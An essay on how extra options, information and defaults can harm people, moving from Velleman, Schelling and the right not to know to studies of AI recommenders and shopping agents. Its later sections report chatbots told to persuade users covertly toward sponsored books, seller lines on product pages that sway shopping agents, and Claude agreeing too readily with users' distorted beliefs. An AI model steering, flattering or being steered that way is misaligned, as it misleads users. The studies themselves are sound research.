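Suppose Ruth values an evening at home at 5 if nobody has invited her anywhere, a colleague's dinner party at 3, and an evening at home after turning the colleague down at 1. If the colleague invites her, she rightly accepts, but she is 2 worse off than if the invitation had never come, because she can no longer stay at home without having refused.

In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher David Velleman argues that an option can harm even people who could decline it. He illustrates this with a dinner invitation, then applies it to euthanasia. He argues that the offer of euthanasia can harm people even if patients never misjudge their own interests, and so never accept when it would be better to decline.

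People ordinarily treat a patient's being alive as a fact, not as the patient's decision. Once a doctor has offered euthanasia, staying alive looks like a choice, and others can ask the patient for reasons. A very ill patient may depend on company for most of what still makes life worth living, and may fear losing that company if friends and family find the reasons unconvincing. The family may be paying for the patient's care or exhausted by it, and the patient can reasonably guess what they think even if they say nothing. Such a patient may conclude, correctly, that accepting the offer is now better than declining it, although never having received it would have been best.

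Velleman compares this to duelling. In a society obsessed with honour, a man may have good reason to accept a challenge, because declining would ruin him. If the law makes duels impossible, not fighting doesn't reflect on his courage, and he no longer has a reason to fight.

Velleman's argument depends on how families behave, rather than on the usual paternalist claim that people will choose badly if given the chance. He offers no data on this, and some patients would decline euthanasia and find that everyone was relieved. *‘Alive by default’* (2019) describes the burden as falling on the patients whom a law makes eligible for euthanasia, which suggests that a narrower law would burden fewer people. But that law would also turn away more people who want to die and have good reason to.

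The main reply to Velleman is that withholding the option wrongs the people who need it. He agrees that some patients are morally entitled to help in dying. He would permit doctors to offer euthanasia but not require them to, so a doctor could refuse a patient who asked. A patient in unbearable pain would then depend on having a doctor who was willing to offer it.

Velleman accepts a similar reply about refusing treatment. The right to refuse a ventilator can put the same pressure on a patient as an offer of euthanasia, but society has to tolerate that pressure because people have a right not to be treated against their will. He treats euthanasia differently because he thinks, and argues elsewhere, that there is no moral right to end one's life. Someone who believes in that right can accept everything he says about pressure and still conclude that doctors must provide the option. The argument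 from pressure is more persuasive when applied to who should raise the subject of euthanasia.

Velleman observes that leaving someone free to do us a favour can burden them as much as asking for it. Suppose Ruth's assistant finds a cheap train ticket that would let her cousin visit her father on Sunday, and forwards it to the cousin. The cousin can now make the visit, but he can no longer stay at home without having to explain why.

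### Being unable to yield

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a negotiator can gain by having fewer options. A union leader whose members would never approve a pay cut is in a strong position, because management can't get one by holding out. If the members authorize him to accept a cut, management may insist on it. He must then accept it or call a strike, and either may leave him worse off than he would be without the authority.

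The game of chicken shows why. Ana and Ben drive towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Each cell lists Ana's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben swerves | Ben keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Ana swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ana keeps going | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If neither can commit, one solution is for each to keep going a third of the time. They then average about 2.67 each and crash in one game out of nine. If Ana instead throws her steering wheel out of the window while Ben is watching, he can get 2 by swerving or 0 by keeping going, so he swerves and she gets 4.

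The trick works only if Ben sees it in time. If he doesn't, he still keeps going a third of the time, so Ana averages 2.67, as before, but the chance of a crash rises to one in three. If they both throw out their steering wheels, they each get 0.

Ruth might use the same tactic on her rent. She would pay up to £1,200 a month, and the landlord would accept £1,000. If the landlord's assistant finds out that hers is allowed to pay £1,200, it will ask for £1,200. If she limits her assistant to £1,050 and the landlord's assistant can verify this, she may get the flat for £1,050. But if the landlord has already limited his assistant to £1,150 or more, the two assistants will fail to reach a deal that both people wanted.

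Dworkin's example, which Velleman retells, is a night cashier who would rather not be able to open the shop's safe. Being able to open it gives robbers a reason to threaten the cashier, even if the cashier would never open it by mistake. A time lock, which keeps the safe shut until a set hour, removes that reason if a sign on the door lets robbers know about it. Similarly, an assistant that can transfer all of Ruth's father's savings in a minute makes him a better target for telephone fraud. A two-day delay on large transfers, which he could mention to any caller, would reduce that risk, but he would also have to wait when he needed the money himself.

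The secret ballot works in a similar way. Being able to prove how she voted could harm a voter even though she could keep quiet, because her employer could demand the proof and her silence would look like an admission. Schelling argued that voters who can't prove how they voted are hard to threaten and, for the same reason, hard to bribe. The secrecy has to be compulsory, because if it were optional, the employer could tell everyone to waive it.

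### Is a lock just another option?

Someone who thinks that more options are always better can reply that these people have too few, because they lack the option to bind themselves. This reply works in the lunch example. If Ruth can choose in the morning between a restaurant that serves only salad and one that also serves burgers, she chooses the first and gets 5, the same as if burgers didn't exist. A lock is worth up to 2 to her against the mildly tempting burger and up to 3 against the stronger one.

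It works only if she foresees the temptation, can act before it starts and has a lock that holds. Against the stronger burger, a lock that fails half the time leaves her with 3.5 on average instead of 5. People may also not use a lock even when one is available. In a field study reported in *Closing the Responsible Gambling Tool Uptake Gap* (2026), a $10 food voucher didn't significantly raise the share of casino players who signed up for a tool that limits spending.

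The reply is weaker when the harm comes from blame or social pressure. The parents in Annegarn's example could sign a pledge never to enhance a child, but then they would have to justify the pledge. Asking Ruth whether she would like a dinner invitation puts her in much the same position as inviting her.

An optional protection can fail when the person it protects is under pressure from someone with power over her. If an employee can choose whether to keep her vote secret, her employer can press her to reveal it. The power to bind oneself can also expose a person to new pressure. For example, a son who hopes to inherit might press his father to lock up his savings for ten years. But a lock can also give people an excuse to refuse requests for money. Giné and colleagues suggest that a locked savings account in the Philippines may have helped people keep money from spouses, relatives and friends,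 since someone whose savings are locked can truthfully say she has nothing to lend.

An assistant that maximizes reachable outcomes would accept the reply and then misapply it. It would gladly get Ruth a lock, because a lock is an extra option. It would also have a reason to discourage her from using it, or to keep a spare key. (A marriage with an exit held ready has the same defect, though people usually marry for better reasons than self-control.)

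### When an assistant may take an option away

The clearest case is when a person asks for an option to be removed. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant one morning to block betting sites for three months, then at midnight tells it to unblock them. If the assistant obeys at once, the block was useless. If it refuses until the three months are up, it overrides an adult's present decision.

She can settle this in advance by choosing a delay, so that the block ends a day after she asks to lift it. Her morning decision then holds for one night, which is long enough for most cravings to pass. If she still wants to bet the next evening, the assistant should let her. She can also name exceptions. The Philippine account allowed withdrawals for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

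A limit that a person can undo may give her most of the benefit of a binding one. In *Hard vs. soft commitments*, Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues (2025) had 1,527 people, chosen to resemble a gambling company's customers, play a risk-taking game online. Asking players to set a binding limit made them take less risk, even when the limit later turned out not to be binding. Limits that were binding reduced risk-taking only slightly more. However, the players with non-binding limits had set them as binding ones, so a limit known from the start to be non-binding might do less.

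Users need reminders of long blocks they have set. IAGR's *Rethinking self-exclusion and its role in gambling harm reduction* describes a British scheme with a five-year block that renews unless the user opts out, and the operator emails users about it. An assistant that sent Ruth similar reminders would stop an old decision from binding her after she had forgotten making it.

*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes exclusions from gambling that a relative or an operator starts without the gambler's agreement. But an assistant that works for Ruth shouldn't block anything at her sister's request. A public register can have rules for hearing both sides, while the assistant would be taking one person's word against its own user's.

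Without a specific request from Ruth, the assistant should take only steps that she knows about and can easily reverse, such as moving betting promotions to a folder she can open at any time. Asking her first could insult her by implying that she has a gambling problem. The assistant can avoid this by asking every user the same question during setup. It should ask about kinds of message in general, because a notice that it has just hidden some betting offers would remind her of them.

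An assistant should never remove or hide an option in secret, even if it is right about what is good for the user. If it quietly drops betting sites from Ruth's search results, she may not be able to find them, and she can't object to a filter she doesn't know about. Governments do sometimes remove options without asking each person affected. Central Banking's *Anti-gambling nudges can improve household finances* reports on research into Alberta, a Canadian province that took about a quarter of the slot machines out of neighbourhood bars. But the province acted in public, and its voters could demand the machines back.

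These rules deal with options that Ruth already has. When an offer itself causes harm, withdrawing the option afterwards can't undo it, so the assistant has to be careful about what it brings up. If Ruth's father is seriously ill and asks for help keeping track of his pills, the assistant shouldn't suggest assisted dying. If he asks about assisted dying, it should answer him fully, even where Velleman would allow a doctor to withhold information. It is harder to decide whether to mention a risky operation that he hasn't heard of, because asking whether he wants to know about it would reveal that there is something to know.

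## Information as an option and the right not to know

Information seems like a harmless option, because people can use it to match what they do to their circumstances, or ignore it if it is useless. Suppose Ruth can get to work by train or bicycle, and there is a 30% chance that the train won't run. Her assistant can check before she leaves.

| Ruth's plan | Train runs | Train doesn't run | Average |
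|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the station | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Cycle | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Check, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected result for an ideal chooser. The reason is the same as for the council's decision about the nightclub. Ruth could ignore the check and go to the station every day, which would still give her 7 on average. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

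Unreliable information can't hurt her either. A travel app that was right 90% of the time would give her 8.34. One that was right 60% of the time would leave her at 7, because she would go to the station whatever it showed. David Blackwell proved a more general result in the 1950s. If adding random errors to one source would produce another, the first is at least as good as the second for every decision-maker, whatever they value. Flipping 37.5% of the better app's answers at random would turn it into the worse one, so no ideal traveller should prefer the worse one.

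These results assume that the information is free, that getting it doesn't change the facts, and that the person draws the right conclusions from it. They also assume that the person's beliefs are exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result can fail when those beliefs are imprecise.

### When a belief is good or bad to have

Good's theorem accounts for how well an action turns out, but not for how it feels to expect good or bad news. Suppose someone has a 50% risk of an untreatable disease, and their well-being equals the square root of their chance of being healthy. Without a test, their well-being is √0.5, or about 0.71. A test would make it 1 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.5. If they can't act on the result, even a free test lowers their well-being by about 0.21 on average.

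The loss comes from the shape of the curve. The test would make no difference on average if well-being equalled the chance of being healthy, and it would raise average well-being from 0.25 to 0.5 if well-being equalled the square of that chance. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) explain in *Information Avoidance* that any curve that bends like the square root gives people reason to avoid information they can't use. They think this predicts far too much avoidance, since participants in one experiment paid for information that could not have changed their decision.

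A useful result can make up for the loss. Half the people at this risk have the disease, so the test would be worth taking if knowing in time let those people plan better and this was worth more than 0.41 to each of them.

Whether the 0.21 is a real loss depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist has to count it, because hope is pleasant even when it is mistaken. A desire theorist would count it if the person wants to keep hoping, but the test doesn't affect whether their desire to be healthy is fulfilled. On an objective-list theory that includes knowledge, the person gains something good from the test even when the news is bad.

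The aims of preserving options and expanding a person's control also conflict over whether an assistant should reveal a test result. A person can put off a test until next year but can't unlearn the result, so an assistant built to preserve options has a reason not to reveal it. An assistant built to expand the person's control has a reason to reveal it, since knowing more about one's situation never lowers average empowerment.

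### What people at risk of Huntington's disease do

Huntington's disease impairs movement, thinking and mood. It usually starts between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene variant that causes it, and everyone who has the variant will eventually become ill. A blood test has been able to detect the variant since 1993, yet only about 15–26% of people at risk take it before they have symptoms, according to *It's being part of the big picture*.

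Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people at risk for Huntington disease in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the genetic test when they joined the study. About 7% took it over the next ten years. That figure may be low because the study left out people who had already been tested, though Oster and colleagues argue that testing is about as rare among people at risk in general. Cost doesn't explain much of the reluctance. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, and 20% of participants called financial cost an important reason for not testing, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

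Untested participants were also too optimistic. Examiners looked for early signs of the disease but didn't tell participants what they found. When the examiner was at least 99% sure that an untested person had the disease, that person put their own risk of carrying the variant at 52% on average, and 11% of this group said they had no chance of carrying it. People who knew they carried the variant were more than twice as likely to retire during the study as people who knew they didn't. People who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who knew they didn't carry it, though one might expect a rate between the two.

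Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which untested people can believe what they like but must act on it. Let p be the true risk, Ω the harm from planning for a healthy life and then falling ill, and δ the weight a person gives to looking forward to the future. For someone who acts as if healthy, a test that costs C is worth

$$p\,(\Omega-\delta)-C$$

With probability p, the test prevents the planning mistake but also ends a pleasant belief. If Ω is 0.4 and δ is 0.3, the test is worth 0.05 at a 50% risk, before subtracting the expense and effort of taking it, so a small inconvenience could put someone off. At a 75% risk it is worth 0.075. This increase fits the finding that people were more likely to take the test as their symptoms got worse. If δ is larger than Ω, the person should refuse even a free test.

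Some of the optimism may be a symptom of Huntington's, which can damage the ability to notice one's own impairments (Klinowski and Paulsen, 2013, *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*). Patients who know they carry the variant still overrate their own abilities, though they judge other people's accurately. The model can't explain why the participants with the most visible symptoms were the most likely to say they had no risk. But damage from the disease can't explain why people without the variant avoid the test, and even participants with few symptoms adjusted their beliefs very little. Both explanations probably apply, so Huntington's is an uncertain guide to how people respond to news about other diseases.

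### Avoiding news in other settings

The clearest evidence that people avoid information comes from those who give up money to stay ignorant. Golman and colleagues describe a study by Ganguly and Tasoff that offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the milder virus, and 16% did so for the one they considered more serious.

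People are much more willing to learn a test result when they can act on it. In a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi, 33–47% wanted a genetic test for an untreatable condition and 80–93% wanted one for a treatable condition. Even so, some people avoid information that could save their lives. Women whose possible breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are stable or fading.

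Huntington's may become treatable. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the US drug regulator is due to decide by 1 May 2027 on what could be the first approved treatment to slow the disease. The main evidence compares treated patients with similar people from another study rather than with a placebo group, and the regulator hasn't yet concluded that the treatment works.

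### Living with the result

The square-root example assumes that bad news hurts permanently and that uncertainty is comfortable. Evidence on the first assumption is mixed. *Living with Risk, Aging with Uncertainty* (Mariano Juárez, 2025) reviewed 22 publications, including qualitative studies and case studies, about people who knew their genetic risk of Huntington's disease before they became ill. A positive result could lead people to grieve in advance and constantly check for symptoms, but some built support networks or came to accept the risk. A review of this kind can't show how common each reaction is or how long it lasts.

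*Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* notes that even after a positive result, carriers don't know when the disease will start, how severe it will be or how fast it will progress.

Uncertainty can be worse than bad news. Golman and colleagues describe a study by Smith and others of patients whose bowel surgery left them with an external pouch. Those whose operation was permanent became happier over six months, until they were as happy as the general population. Those who might later have it reversed started slightly happier and became steadily more miserable. The study suggests that a person's mood just after getting a result is a poor guide to how they will feel later. But it compared kinds of operation, so it doesn't show that people at risk of Huntington's would feel better if they took the test.

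### The dispute over a right

European and international law recognize a right not to know. Article 10 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention (1997) says that people are entitled to know any information collected about their health, but that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". UNESCO's declaration on the human genome, from the same year, calls for respecting each person's decision whether to learn the results of a genetic examination. *The best interests of the child and the return of results* explains that national law may limit the European right by allowing doctors to inform someone against their wishes if that could help prevent a disease or protect another person.

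Philosophers disagree about whether there is a right not to know (Davies 2021). Davies discusses a case from Roberto Andorno in which Peter takes part in a study and declines to learn whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease. Andorno (2004) defends Peter's choice on grounds of autonomy, arguing that Peter knows what kind of result he is refusing and that deciding what to learn about oneself is part of running one's own life. On this view, the right applies only once someone has said that they don't want to know.

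Rosamond Rhodes argued in 1998 that autonomy supports the opposite conclusion, because people can't govern their lives without the facts that bear on their decisions. If Peter later decides when to retire, he will indeed do so without knowing something important, but his earlier refusal is no less his own. He may accept that some of his later decisions will be less well informed, just as adults may sign leases that limit what they can do later.

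Rhodes's other objection, that relatives have claims too, is harder to answer. *The relative importance of undesirable truths* describes a hypothetical case in which Francis doesn't want to know whether he has the Huntington's variant, but his son George wants to know his own status. If George inherited his risk through Francis and tests positive, Francis must have the variant. George could promise to keep a bad result to himself, but he would probably share a good one, so Francis could infer a bad result from his silence. Francis would learn something from a good result too, since it would lower his own risk from 50% to about 33%. He can reasonably ask George to be discreet, but a right that stopped George from taking the test would take away George's control over his own life.

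Some writers therefore propose claims that are weaker than a right or shared among relatives. *From a Right to a Preference* (Dive, 2021) treats not wanting to know as a preference that doctors should weigh against other considerations. *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* presents Parker and Lucassen's view that genetic information is like a joint bank account, which family members share unless sharing would put the patient at risk of serious harm.

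When nobody can treat or prevent the disease, a right and a strong preference usually lead to the same advice: leave Peter alone. They differ when the information could save someone's life. That case is hard, and policy has changed on whether patients can decline *secondary findings*, which are results that a laboratory wasn't asked to look for. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised laboratories that sequence patients' genes to check 56 of them for dangerous variants, mostly ones that doctors can act on, and to report what they found whatever the patient preferred. In 2014 it decided that patients should be able to opt out. *Clinicians' discretion to contact patients' at-risk relatives about their genetic risk* describes Australian guidance that allows contact with relatives only if the risk is serious and telling the relative could reduce it.

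### When an assistant finds something nobody asked about

Suppose Ruth gives her assistant access to her medical file and asks when she last had a tetanus jab. While looking for the date, the assistant finds a research result showing that she carries a variant for an untreatable disease. Ruth hasn't yet opened the letter offering her the result.

If the assistant asks only when it has found something, asking Ruth whether she wants to know gives the news away, as with the operation her father hadn't heard of. Suppose 1% of users have such a result in their file. Once Ruth hears the question, the chance that she has one rises from 1% to 100%. If the assistant also asked 10% of users without one, the chance would be about 9%, which is still alarming, and many healthy people would worry for no reason. The chance stays at 1% only if the assistant asks every user.

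As with betting promotions, the assistant should therefore ask everyone during setup, before it opens any file. It could ask separately about findings that someone can act on and findings that nobody can, since people answer so differently in the two cases. *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* also makes a useful distinction between being told about a family risk without asking, deciding whether to take a test, and declining a result that already exists. Someone may want to hear about a family risk so they can decide about testing, but not want the assistant to read out a result.

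Oster and colleagues note that more people say they would take a genetic test than do so when they get the chance, so a quick "yes" during setup is weak evidence that Ruth wants this particular news. Her wishes may also change if she plans to have a child. The assistant could repeat the questions every year, as long as it repeats them for everyone. If regulators approve a treatment for Huntington's, the assistant should likewise tell everyone that they may want to review their settings, because telling only carriers would reveal the result.

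If Ruth prefers not to know, the assistant also has to avoid revealing the finding through its other behavior. If it normally says "nothing else to report" after searching a file and leaves this out for her, she may guess why. She may also guess if it suddenly recommends a neurologist or stops suggesting long-term savings. It should give the tetanus date and behave as it would have without the finding. If she asks directly whether she carries the variant, it should tell her the truth, because her wish not to be told unprompted doesn't permit a lie.

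If Ruth never answered the questions, the assistant should tell her promptly about a serious finding that she can act on. For example, it might say that a scan report from March recommends a follow-up appointment and that the file shows no booking. It may have misread the report, so it should help her check with her doctor instead of announcing a diagnosis. If nobody can act on the finding, it should wait until she asks or answers the general questions, because it can still tell her later but can't undo telling her. The withholding isn't secret if the assistant explained this rule when she gave it access.

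Messages are harder because they contain other people's secrets and news that isn't medical. *Integrating Genetic Information into the Electronic Health Record* discusses records that could reveal to a teenager that the man who raised them isn't their biological father, and notes that the harms of knowing or not knowing are much harder to judge for parentage than for disease. An assistant that comes across a message about parentage while looking for a cousin's address has little basis for deciding that its user would be better off knowing. It should provide the address and not mention the message, unless the user has asked it to look for such things.

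## How AI assistants shape the options people see

Suppose 4,000 flats are available in Ruth's city, and her assistant shows her five. She can still rent any of the 4,000, so she has about 12 bits of choice. But if she never looks beyond the assistant's list, her consideration set is those five flats, or about 2.3 bits.

If an assistant lists flats for a user but leaves out one she would have wanted, and she doesn't look for it herself, her goal-based power falls. Her channel capacity stays the same because the flat is still available. An assistant that protects only the options that exist could therefore shrink the set she considers without lowering its score.

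An AI assistant can shape the options a user sees through the items it retrieves, how it ranks and describes them, and what it does if the user says nothing. Five well-chosen listings may help someone looking for a flat more than 4,000 would, but she may miss a suitable flat and never find out.

### When the person does nothing

Suppose the assistant will renew Ruth's home insurance on Friday unless she tells it not to. Renewal is then the default, and she may stay with it for three reasons, which researchers call ease, endorsement and endowment. Doing nothing takes less effort than switching. She may read the default as a recommendation, especially since she uses the assistant for advice. And she may treat the renewed policy as something she already has, so that switching feels like a loss.

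*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared people who had to opt out with people who had to opt in. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (plausible range 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was about 27 percentage points, although both groups had the same options.

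The results varied widely. Defaults clearly worked in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten and backfired in two. They influenced consumer decisions more than environmental ones, and their influence was stronger when people could take them as advice or as the status quo.

Averages like this can be too high if researchers publish mainly the studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and concluded that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They warned, though, that such checks are less reliable when results vary as much as these did.

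Later work on nudges, which steer people without removing options, gives weaker evidence that they work. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a broader set of studies collected by Mertens and colleagues. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, the effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence didn't settle whether there was any effect. When the analysis used only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure for that category was 0.23, and the evidence leaned towards a real effect. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) describes a second correction, by Szászi and colleagues, that put the average for all nudges at about zero.

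The blog Data Colada criticized these averages for pooling very different kinds of nudge. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues call this an important issue. The corrections also concern a different collection of studies, so the 27 points may be about right for the settings Jachimowicz and colleagues covered. But a developer shouldn't expect the same figure from a new assistant.

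The time people take to decide may explain some of the variation. White and colleagues (2021) report in *The Limits of Defaults* that defaults had more influence when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. If this holds for assistants, a message giving Ruth ten minutes to stop the renewal would steer her more than one giving her until Friday.

### Brands that never make the list

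In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to recommend cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. They gave each model each request 40 times, producing 1,200 lists of up to five brands. They then compared the lists with a set of major brands, drawn mainly from market data, to see which were missing.

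All 240 lists of drills contained DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, which left no room for Craftsman or Black+Decker. No model recommended a jacket from L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer, or a coffee maker from Braun or Philips. (The paper also reports five cruise lines that appeared every time, but this can't be exactly right, because a sixth, Disney, made a few of the lists.)

A brand's fame didn't reliably predict whether it appeared on the lists. How often people searched for the brand on Google was a better predictor, though this doesn't show that searches cause recommendations. For drills and jackets, the models favoured premium brands, so a shopper with little money might never see the brand that suits them best.

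Stating one's needs helped, but not reliably. Malthouse and colleagues wrote 20 detailed requests for each product, including one from a teacher who wanted a tough, affordable jacket for school trips. With these requests, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of drill lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4% of jacket lists, both up from 0%. When the requests used phrases from the brands' marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. So the models had information about both brands but usually left them out unless the request closely described the brand. A shopper who had never heard of L.L.Bean would be unlikely to write such a request.

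Malthouse and colleagues chose these two brands because the models had omitted them, so the increases may not be typical. They also turned off web search, and an assistant that searches shops' websites might produce different lists.

### An accurate shortlist that leads to a worse choice

A shortlist can leave a buyer worse off even when it ranks the best option first. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) show this in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, using a model in which people give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more.

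Suppose three coffee machines are worth 10, 7 and 2 to Ruth and cost 6, 3.5 and 1.5 on the same scale. The first would leave her 4 better off, the second 3.5 and the third 0.5. Now suppose she compares two machines at a time and gives only 70% weight to price or quality, whichever differs by the smaller ratio.

| Machines she compares | What stands out | How good the best machine seems | How good the other seems |
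|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | Quality (5 times higher, at 4 times the price) | 10 − 0.7 × 6 = 5.8 | 2 − 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.95 |
| Best and middle | Price (1.7 times higher, for 1.4 times the quality) | 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1.0 | 0.7 × 7 − 3.5 = 1.4 |

A buyer picks the best of three machines when a shop stocks only the best and the worst, but she picks the middle one when an assistant correctly shows her the top two, which leaves her 0.5 worse off. In Guo and colleagues' model, some buyers lose in this way even when the best product gets cheaper, though buyers as a whole can still gain. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that developers should check what people choose from a list as well as whether the ranking is right.

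### Experiments with shoppers

Zac and Gal, writing in *ProMarket*, describe an experiment in which 265 people each had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. Some used ordinary online search, while others used ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items.

People who used a chatbot spent more. The increase was largest with the steering version, at over €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. The items they bought weren't rated higher on Amazon, although customer ratings are a rough guide to quality. The chatbots seem to have shifted attention from best-selling products to well-known brands. People who used them also reported less trust and found the task harder, so greater trust in the advice doesn't explain the extra spending.

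*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored, so about 20% of people would choose one by chance. Participants who used a chatbot got one of five leading models.

| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
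|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The neutral chatbot did not differ significantly from search, so the persuasion mattered much more than the chat format. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence either. (The accuracy figures count anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Only 22% of people noticed any in the openly persuasive version without labels, but those who did usually identified the right books.)

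It is less clear whether persuasion harmed these readers. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, but the sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbot had pushed them without regard to whether they suited the reader.

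A chatbot can also narrow what people see even when it isn't trying to sell anything. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to choose from about 4,000 live events. Participants used a menu of filters, a chatbot or both, and some won either a ticket to their event or cash. The researchers checked that the same query returned nearly the same events in each version.

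| | Filters | Chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event (out of 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |

People who used only the chatbot were less satisfied with their event than people who had only filters or both tools, and took longer to find it. They also valued the event less than people who had both tools, but not significantly less than people who had only filters. The chatbot-only group did worse mainly because of people who were browsing. Those looking for a particular artist, venue or team did as well with the chatbot, and adding a chatbot to the filters did no harm.

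Allu and Kagan suggest two reasons. Without a menu, people had to guess what was on offer, so they searched too narrowly or asked for events that weren't in the catalogue. A person who doesn't know that the city has a puppet theatre, for example, won't ask for one, however good the model is. People also put their effort into writing requests and then often picked something near the top of the results. Newer models did no better than an older one.

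Assistants can also introduce people to unfamiliar options. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zheng and others in which tools that suggest search queries widened the range of options people considered and the variety of what they consumed. The models that Malthouse and colleagues tested prominently featured Viking, a cruise line much less well known than Disney, so someone who had heard only of Disney would have learned of an alternative. A chatbot that began by listing the kinds of event available might help people who are browsing in the same way.

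### Agents that choose for people

If a shopper tells an agent to buy a kettle and doesn't compare any herself, the seller's wording has to influence only the agent. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports over 80,000 trials that tested 17 models as shopping agents. In each trial, the agent looked at two similar products and put one in the basket. The researchers sometimes added a line to one product's page, such as one calling it a best seller or an expert's top pick.

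When the products had the same price and rating, the added line made Claude Sonnet 4 about 56 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and GPT-4o about 62. The added lines did not affect GPT-4.1 Nano, which nearly always picked the first product it was shown.

An agent can reasonably follow an expert's recommendation when two products are otherwise equal, so a large effect from such recommendations isn't necessarily a fault. It is a fault if the agent doesn't check whether the claim is true. Choosing a product because of the order of the pages is harder to defend.

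The results only partly support Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people. Thirty people made the same choices between products whose prices and ratings could differ, and the added lines shifted their choices by 9.9 points. On those pairs, eight of the 17 models shifted more than people did and nine shifted less. The difference between models and people was clearer for ratings. A higher rating raised a product's chances of being chosen by over 30 points for 14 of the models, compared with 5 points for people. The human figures are imprecise because only 30 people took part, and newer models may behave differently.

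User instructions strongly affected the six models tested with them. Telling an agent that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations almost removed the influence of the added lines. Telling it that the user values these recommendations made it follow the lines almost every time and largely ignore price and ratings. If Ruth mentions that she is on a tight budget, such an agent may buy the cheapest kettle even when a much better one costs £2 more.

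An agent can also make a sensible purchase that its user wouldn't have made. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then language-model agents were given those people's profiles and the same tasks. The agents usually made the same decision as their human counterparts about whether to buy something, but only about 2% of pairs chose the same product. The study doesn't show how often the same person would choose the same product twice, so some of the mismatch may reflect the size of Amazon's catalogue.

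Delegation does have an advantage in the coffee machine example. An agent that knew what each machine was worth to Ruth would buy the best one, because it wouldn't be distracted by the price difference.

### Beliefs that rule options out

An AI assistant can narrow the options a person considers without listing any. If Ruth describes an argument with her sister and the assistant calls her sister toxic, Ruth can still phone her sister, but she may stop considering it.

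*Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations with Claude that might leave users with distorted beliefs, or in which Claude might make value judgements for them or take over decisions that should reflect their values. A language model flagged a severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe risk, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Including moderate risks, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of the three risks, compared with under 1% of those about software.

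In conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, Claude agreed too readily with users' existing views more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. These views were most commonly about another person's thoughts or feelings. When users handed over decisions, Claude often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged.

The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the assistant. The risk ratings are also approximate. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

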